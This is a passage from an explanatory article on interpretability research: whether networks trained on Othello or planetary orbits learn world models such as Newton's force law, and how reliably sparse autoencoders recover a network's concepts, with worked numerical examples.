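Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the networks use the board that a linear probe reads from their last layer. If the networks do, moves that confuse the probe should lead to more illegal replies. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that chose such moves caused an illegal reply in only 54 per cent of games, less often than an opponent that moved at random. In most of their networks, they found no sign that this board affects the next move. Earlier layers may still use a board, as the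 middle layers of Othello-GPT do.

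## Planetary orbits and Newton's laws

The tests on taxi routes and chess games examine a network on the task it has learned. But people often fine-tune a trained network on a different task, and then it matters how the network generalises from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this and applies it mainly to planetary orbits, where the reference structure is a law of physics.

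In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, one of two special points inside the ellipse. This rule predicts the planets' positions very precisely but doesn't explain why the orbits have that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that pulls each planet towards the sun, and his laws also apply to many problems besides orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's concepts.

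### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine how a learner should treat new inputs. After 1, 2 and 4, one learner may predict 8 and another 7, and both predictions fit the examples. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose when more than one fits the data. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no learner beats another on average across all possible functions, so each can only do well on the functions it favours.

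A world model narrows down the possible functions. If an answer depends only on the Othello board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board must get the same answer. A network that has learned the board should therefore favour functions with this property when it learns a new task.

The inductive bias probe tests this. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations. For a world with a finite number of states, the researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs and record its answers for other inputs. Then they start again with new random labels, 100 times in all. The examples may not determine the label of every state, so the researchers don't measure accuracy. Instead, they check two patterns in the answers:

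- R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer.
- D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is 1 minus how often two inputs in different states get the same answer.

Suppose inputs *p* and *q* lead to state A, while *r* and *s* lead to state B. The table shows the answers of four fine-tuned copies, one for each way of labelling the two states.

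| Label of A | Label of B | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This network treats *q* as if it led to state B. The inputs *p* and *q* get the same answer from two of the four copies, and *r* and *s* get the same answer from all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. Among the pairs in different states, *p* matches *r* and *s* twice each, and *q* matches them four times each. That makes 12 matches out of 16, so D-IB is 4/16, or 0.25.

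A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On this scale, both scores in the example are 0.5, because the R-IB is halfway between 0.5, the result of coin flips, and 1, while the D-IB is half its ideal value. The two measures are only useful together, since a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

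The result doesn't depend on how the state is described. A linear probe decodes Othello boards much better when the pieces are labeled "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white, but the inductive bias probe only requires knowing whether two boards are the same.

Orbits have infinitely many states, so Vafa and colleagues use a graded version of their test. They measure the average difference between the network's answers to two inputs across many small tasks, and compare it with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network generalises by state, it should give similar answers wherever the oracle does.

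### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the attraction between planets, which is very weak. In each system, they recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months. They divided the range of each coordinate, −50 to 50 times the distance between the earth and the sun, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

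The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that just repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks, where each output was a weighted sum of the quantities in Newton's description of the state: masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

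They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. Newton's law for the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is

*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers gave the transformer the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that found the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well on the same task.

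Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to find out what law the predictions followed. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers by combining building blocks such as addition, multiplication and sine. Given forces of 36, 9 and 4 at distances of 1, 2 and 3, for example, it should find 36/*r*². They fine-tuned the transformer again, on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and applied symbolic regression to five random samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The method found Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

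Three of the transformer's five formulas don't contain the distance and can only produce values between 0.54 and 1. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well, so the transformer may not follow five separate laws. But its predictions clearly do not follow Newton's law.

The oracle had an advantage, however, because it received the planet's mass directly. The transformer could hardly work out this mass from positions, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall equally fast. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which is enough in principle to infer factors that stay constant along an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably.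 Symbolic regression then gave *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining points were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

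### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a version of the earlier three-position track with up to five positions. They compared transformers with networks such as LSTMs and Mamba-2, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. The untrained networks in the table started the small tasks from random weights.

| Network | Five-position track, R-IB | Five-position track, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
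|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the track, all the trained networks shown chose legal moves every time, but the transformer's scores were far from perfect. In Othello, training on games left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so it became more likely to treat different boards as the same.

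The networks confused different states more often when those states had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves, such as positions 2 and 3 on the five-position track, and for pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. All five types of network they tested showed this gap, both on the track and in Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, many of the boards were wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves.

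This grouping fits the training task. When a network predicts the next move in a random game, telling apart boards with the same legal moves helps little at that step, although the network would still need to tell them apart to predict later moves.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 labelled examples per task instead of 100, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.58 and 0.85. Networks can therefore be meaningfully compared only under the same conditions. The Othello inputs were openings of at most ten moves, so the results may not hold for later positions, where discs have changed colour many times.

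A low score would matter most if it predicted poor results on useful new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three tasks that depend on the board, such as judging whether there are more black or white discs. They report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between accuracy on these tasks and the ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB, and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. But they don't say whether the correlations are positive or negative. Recalculating them from the published figures for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives negative correlations of almost the same size, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Much of this is due to one untrained network with a D-IB of 0.99, whose ratio is far higher than any other.

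The transformer is a clearer counterexample. Training on Othello games raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent at judging which colour has more discs, although it did not improve either of its scores on the inductive bias probe. The network learned something from the games that helped with a new task about the board, even if the training did not make it generalise strictly by board.

### Changing how the network receives positions

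In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how it received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins had its own token, and the network started with an unrelated list of random numbers for each token. It therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

Liu and colleagues examined these lists in the network that Vafa's group had released. A linear probe recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, it broke up into four blurred clusters. They argue that a network with such a poor map cannot arrive at Newton's law, because calculating a force requires an accurate distance.

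They then studied what improves the map, using small networks and simple waves in one dimension. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · *D*^(−1.15) · *V*^1.33

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by 2^1.33, or about 2.5, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. The benefit of extra data shrank as the training set grew to 100 million tokens, so using fewer bins helped more than adding data. But too few bins make the predicted positions imprecise.

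Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's group had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. The network uses each predicted position as input for the next prediction, so small errors can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that received ordinary numbers performed better than the best token-based networks for every size of training set.

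These changes improved the predictions, but the network still didn't represent the force precisely. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how many past positions it received. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to estimate the next one if the force is known. With a time step of Δ*t* and an acceleration of *a*,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + *a*Δ*t*²

Suppose a planet is moving straight away from the sun, and its last two distances were 0.90 and 1.00. Without gravity, it would next be at 1.10. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the acceleration at a distance of 1 is 1 towards the sun and the time step is 0.2. Gravity therefore reduces the next distance by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to 1.06.

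They trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One was the strength and direction of the force. The other described the ellipse by the lengths of its two axes and a vector that indicates its orientation and elongation.

| Past positions the network receives | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
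| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Networks with longer contexts were also more accurate at predicting positions far ahead, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

The simulation was simpler than the original, which matters for the two-step result. Every star had the same mass, so the network could learn one fixed relation between distance and acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, so a network with a context of two could not reliably predict the next position in that data. It would need at least a third position to estimate how strongly the orbit bends.

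The high score for force also needs care. Rearranging the formula above gives

*a* ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δ*t*²

A linear probe can therefore estimate the two components of the force whenever the activations contain the last two positions and the predicted one. Under Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, a quantity this easy to read from the output is not "emergent". The strength of the force is better evidence, because it is not a weighted sum of positions.

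### Fine-tuning that erases what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault instead. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it can destroy the concepts researchers want to measure. The team repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared fine-tuning with probes that leave the weights unchanged. They tested on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

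| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |
| Linear probe on raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |

The force is therefore much easier to read from the frozen network than from the raw positions, and fine-tuning the whole network removes this advantage. Internò and colleagues traced this loss to the middle and later layers. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before.

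They suggest that the fine-tuning data caused this, because the star's mass was the same in every example. A network can reduce its error on such narrow data without keeping everything it had learned about orbits in general. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five nonsensical formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues say those came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different star masses.

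The frozen probe's result also conflicts with part of Liu and colleagues' explanation. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that a network cannot learn the correct world model without built-in assumptions, such as treating nearby positions alike. Internò and colleagues added no such assumptions, yet their probe could largely read the force from the network. A poor map in the first layer may matter less than Liu and colleagues thought, since later layers can improve it. But the probe's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, well below the two-step network's 0.999, although the two groups used different test data.

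Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's predictions gave 1/*r*² plus an extra term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The 1/*r*² term is correct, but in Newton's law the masses multiply it instead of appearing in a separate term. Raw positions are also a weak baseline, because the force is a simple but nonlinear function of distance. A linear probe on positions cannot capture it, but a small nonlinear network might do much better.

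Fine-tuning can also make a network appear better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict the next state of three simulations of gas in and around stars, then tested whether the total internal energy could be read from the networks.

In a simulation of a red supergiant, the best network predicted the gas well, and a linear probe of the frozen network produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true energy. In a supernova simulation, all the networks predicted the gas poorly, and the best probe of a frozen network had an average error of 140 per cent and a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent and raised the correlation to 0.71. But fine-tuning had taught the network to estimate energy from the new labels, so the improvement is weak evidence about what it had represented before.

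Fine-tuning an untrained network for comparison, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello and the track, would help to reveal this problem. If it does as well as the trained network, the original training contributed nothing. The inductive bias probe is also less prone to this problem, because it uses few labels and checks how the network generalises from them instead of how accurate it becomes.

### Readable forces and forces in use

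Internò and colleagues' result does not refute Vafa and colleagues' because the two groups measured different things. Internò and colleagues used a probe to test whether the force can be read from the frozen network's activations. Vafa and colleagues define what they test as a learning procedure, which includes the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning discards the force, a network fine-tuned to predict forces will predict them badly, even though the information was there at the start. Training only a linear read-out would work better. Internò and colleagues also fine-tuned only on force, so they did not repeat the 100 small tasks of the inductive bias probe.

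Even if a probe can read the force from a network, the network may not use it to predict orbits. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this kind of gap with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. Their model stored the exact state of the cart and pole, so probes could read it with a perfect R² of 1. When they added noise to the model's calculation of how the state would change, the probes scored just as well, but the predictions drifted from the true motion and the controller that relied on them performed worse.

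Probes can also pick up directions that have little influence on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions with the largest effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, while edits along the probes' directions became much more effective.

Researchers could test orbit networks directly by editing their activations, as in the Othello comparison. In the earlier example, gravity reduced the planet's next distance from 1.10 to 1.06. If researchers doubled the force in the activations and the network used it as Newton's laws require, the predicted distance should fall to 1.02. Liu's and Internò's groups based their published results on reading the force, not on editing it.

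A model can make a wrong prediction even if it has learned the right law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tests models that generate video. Given two seconds of earlier footage, five of the six models reproduced the physical laws at all three levels of the test. But to produce the right motion, a model must also start from the right state and pass it on correctly from one stretch of video to the next. Otherwise it may apply a correct law to the wrong state, like the taxi model that lost track of its position.

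### Several correct descriptions of an orbit

Liu and colleagues treat Newton's description as the deeper one and compare the Keplerian network to a curve-fitter. But the ellipse is also correct for a single planet around a star, because Newton's law implies it. A network that represents the ellipse's axes and orientation therefore has concepts that correspond to something real, so both networks do well by the criterion of correspondence.

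A network could also predict every orbit in the original training data without representing forces. The simulated planets did not attract each other, and Vafa and colleagues computed the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse at any time.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the ellipse is better for predicting a single planet's path far ahead from noisy positions. If a second planet is heavy enough to disturb the first, or a spacecraft fires its engine, the path is no longer a fixed ellipse, but Newton's laws still apply once the extra force is included. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in such unfamiliar situations. Testing this would require data for which the ellipse and Newton's laws give different predictions.

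To use Vafa and colleagues' probe, someone must first choose a description to test. A poor score for Newton's state means that the network does not generalise by masses, positions and velocities as the oracle does. The network might still generalise by the shape of the ellipse, which could be tested with a separate set of small tasks based on that shape. Vafa and colleagues tested an alternative description of this kind for Othello, checking whether networks group boards by their legal moves. They leave the automatic search for a network's own description to future work.

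In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even a network that tracks the right states and predicts their changes may lack what people call understanding. One of their examples, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model of the individual dominoes can predict this and trace it back through the neighbouring dominoes, which never fall either. A better explanation is that 641 is prime, so no test for a divisor succeeds.

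Both accounts of the dominoes are true, as are both accounts of the orbit. Someone repairing the machine needs to know which domino knocks over which, but to explain why it gives the same result when the dominoes are arranged differently, they need the concept of a prime number.

Gupta and Pruthi also discuss Niels Bohr's theory that electrons can occupy only certain orbits around the nucleus. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they argue that understanding the theory takes more than picturing electrons jumping between orbits. A person must also know that the theory solved the problem of why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Similarly, a network could compute gravitational forces perfectly without representing why physicists introduced them.

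One reply is that a world model could include such abstract facts among its states, for example a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi accept that this would answer their examples, but object that it makes the claim "understanding is having a world model" almost impossible to refute, since one could always add another state to cover a failure. The objection applies less to the experiments on orbits, because researchers specify the states before they test the network. A network can then fail the test for force and pass the test for ellipses, and each result is evidence about that concept.

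## Feature lists found by sparse autoencoders

Every test so far starts from a concept researchers already had in mind, such as the colour of a disc or the strength of a force. A network may also use concepts that nobody thought to test. Researchers look for these with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which turn a network's activations into a long list of candidate concepts without labels.

### Why single units mix concepts

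The simplest list of features would have one entry for each unit, but many units respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

For example, three concepts can share a layer with two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying them by each direction gives strengths of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a later layer that ignores negative values recovers the correct strengths. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both strengths are calculated as about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.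 It would also explain the mixed units, since the first unit's activation here depends on all three concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret units in Inception V1, the network that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata attributes them instead to flaws in the design of the later layers and to weak tools for examining units. In a network with an improved design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no newer model whose units people could predict better than those of Inception V1. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study units directly and would have less need for SAEs.

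### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a list of strengths *z*, one for each latent, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *x̂* of the activations:

*z* = max(0, *W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*₀*z* + *b*₀

Here *W*ₑ and *W*₀ are tables of weights, and *b*ₑ and *b*₀ are lists of constants. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of *W*₀. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results. Training reduces the loss

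*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ · (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large strengths, which keeps most latents at zero for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4), all the constants are zero, and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 reproduce *x* exactly, and so do strengths of 0, 0 and 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one latent. An encoder with the weights (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) produces this solution. The first latent gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, the second also gets 0, and the third gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

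Other designs control the number of active latents differently. TopK keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across many inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested lists of increasing size.

Many researchers hoped that the latents would be the network's own concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal list as unique, complete and atomic (no entry splits into simpler ones). In principle, people could search such a list for signs of a dangerous property, such as a tendency to lie.

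### Recovering planted features

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, with varying strengths, drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the data.

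When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations (explained variance is R² for whole lists of activations). Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK's success shows that the task was solvable, so the other designs must have learned different directions that also reconstruct the inputs fairly well.

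In text, some concepts are far more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues imitated this by having the rarest features appear in about 3 in a million inputs and the most common in about 6 in a hundred. Each of the four SAE designs now explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Most of the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most common 9 per cent of features accounted for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, so an SAE could reconstruct much of the data without finding the rarer ones.

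The planted features occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues also tried artificial activations in which features were correlated and formed hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a planted feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs.

### Random baselines on real models

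Reconstruction is only one of the measures that people use to judge SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues examined three more on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

- Interpretability: one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict whether other texts activate it.
- Sparse probing: a probe that receives only the most informative latent predicts a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment.
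- Causal editing: the researchers replace some latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language.

They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the "frozen decoder", each latent's direction keeps its random starting value. In the "soft-frozen decoder", each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the "frozen encoder", random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent.

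The best baselines scored close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the BatchTopK scores show that the sparse probing and causal editing results come from different baselines.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
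| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two designs and three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Still, the gaps are small given that the baselines lack a component meant to carry the learned concepts. On sparse probing, where random guessing scores 0.50, the frozen-encoder baseline covers well over half the distance between chance and the trained SAE's score.

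The baselines are also only partly random. A direction in the soft-frozen decoder can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and 0.6 to the direction of a real concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is high in a layer with 2,304 activations, where random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot about real concepts. Both decoder baselines also have fully trained encoders, so their latents can learn to activate on meaningful groups of texts. This may be why their descriptions fit so well.

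*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems with the measures themselves. It audited six from *SAEBench* (2025), the standard set of tests for SAEs. Scores on two of them, neither used by Korznikov's group, could fall as an SAE trained for longer. For sparse probing with one latent, Chanin estimates that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three training runs. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of 5, but even this did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

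The random baselines are therefore mainly evidence against the measures, which is also how Korznikov and colleagues interpret them. The test with planted features is more direct evidence against the SAEs, because it compares their latents with the features that were planted. How far its result applies to language models depends on how closely the models' concepts resemble random directions.

### Latents that change with the random seed

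If SAEs found a network's own concepts, training another SAE on the same network should produce the same list of features. Any differences come from the SAE. Marconato and colleagues suggest retraining the network itself, which tests whether the network's concepts are stable.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

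The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, but only 30 per cent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents have clear meanings, so a single SAE misses some interpretable concepts. For example, one unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

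Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable explanation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and more of them responded to word fragments or punctuation.

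To test how much the unstable latents matter, the researchers set groups of latents to zero and fed the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2. Removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Some unstable latents could still be important, because a rare concept can matter a lot in the few texts where it occurs.

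Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different SAEs lie in much the same region of the activation space. Suppose several concepts lie in one plane, and one SAE describes positions in it with three directions 120 degrees apart, while another uses three directions halfway between those. Both sets cover the plane, but the closest matches between them have a similarity of only 0.5, so no latent would count as shared.

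The researchers reproduced this effect with 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared region can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with the simple penalty on strengths had only 0.3 per cent unstable latents, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. This gave a more stable list without losing much explained variance.

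### When two latents count as the same

These results depend on which latents count as matching. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways two latents can be similar. They can have similar directions, be activated by similar inputs, or have similar effects on the model's output. The paper proves that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or be active on exactly the same inputs but have perpendicular directions.

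They propose replacing the yes-or-no match with shares. They give each latent a weight based on its average squared activation, then distribute that weight over the latents of the other SAE, favouring those that are active on the same inputs. In a very small model trained on children's stories, a latent in each of two SAEs responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this covered only 54.76 per cent of the second's weight, so the second latent is broader and contains almost all of the first.

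In larger models, the latents that together carry 10 per cent of the total weight caused 28 to 40 per cent of the measured disagreement between SAEs. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents tend to activate rarely.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared effects on the output in two models that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test removes a latent's contribution from one layer and records how the output changes, then does the same for the latent's match in another SAE. If the two changes are *u* and *v*, the pair passes when

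|*v* − *u*|² / |*u*|² ≤ 0.25

A match just passes if it causes the same change at half the size. The pass rates were 12, 41 and 70 per cent of pairs in three combinations of model, layer and SAE size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Unlike the measures in Korznikov's experiment, this one clearly separates trained SAEs from random ones. But a random direction could hardly pass, because removing it shifts the activations in an unrelated direction.

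In the combination with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their directions and their encoder weights had similarities above 0.7. Li also tried to imitate each removed latent with a weighted mixture of all the latents in the other SAE. Among pairs with weaker matches, at most 11 passed in any combination. So even if two SAEs cover the same region of the activation space, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, researchers may be unable to reproduce the effect of one latent with latents from the other.

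### Missing and composite concepts

The features on a list can also depend on its length. Leask and colleagues tested whether short lists are complete by "stitching" SAEs, which means adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent mostly repeats something the smaller SAE already represents, so the stitched SAE counts it twice.

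In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half that size, while the rest had one. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had similarities to it of only about 0.3.

Larger SAEs are more complete, but their latents are less likely to be atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might have six latents, with "blue" and "square" both active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. The loss is lower with the combined latent for the same reason that it was lower with a single strength of 5 than with strengths of 3 and 4 in the earlier example.

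To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of activations. It expressed each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

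The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain information specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Absorbed concepts

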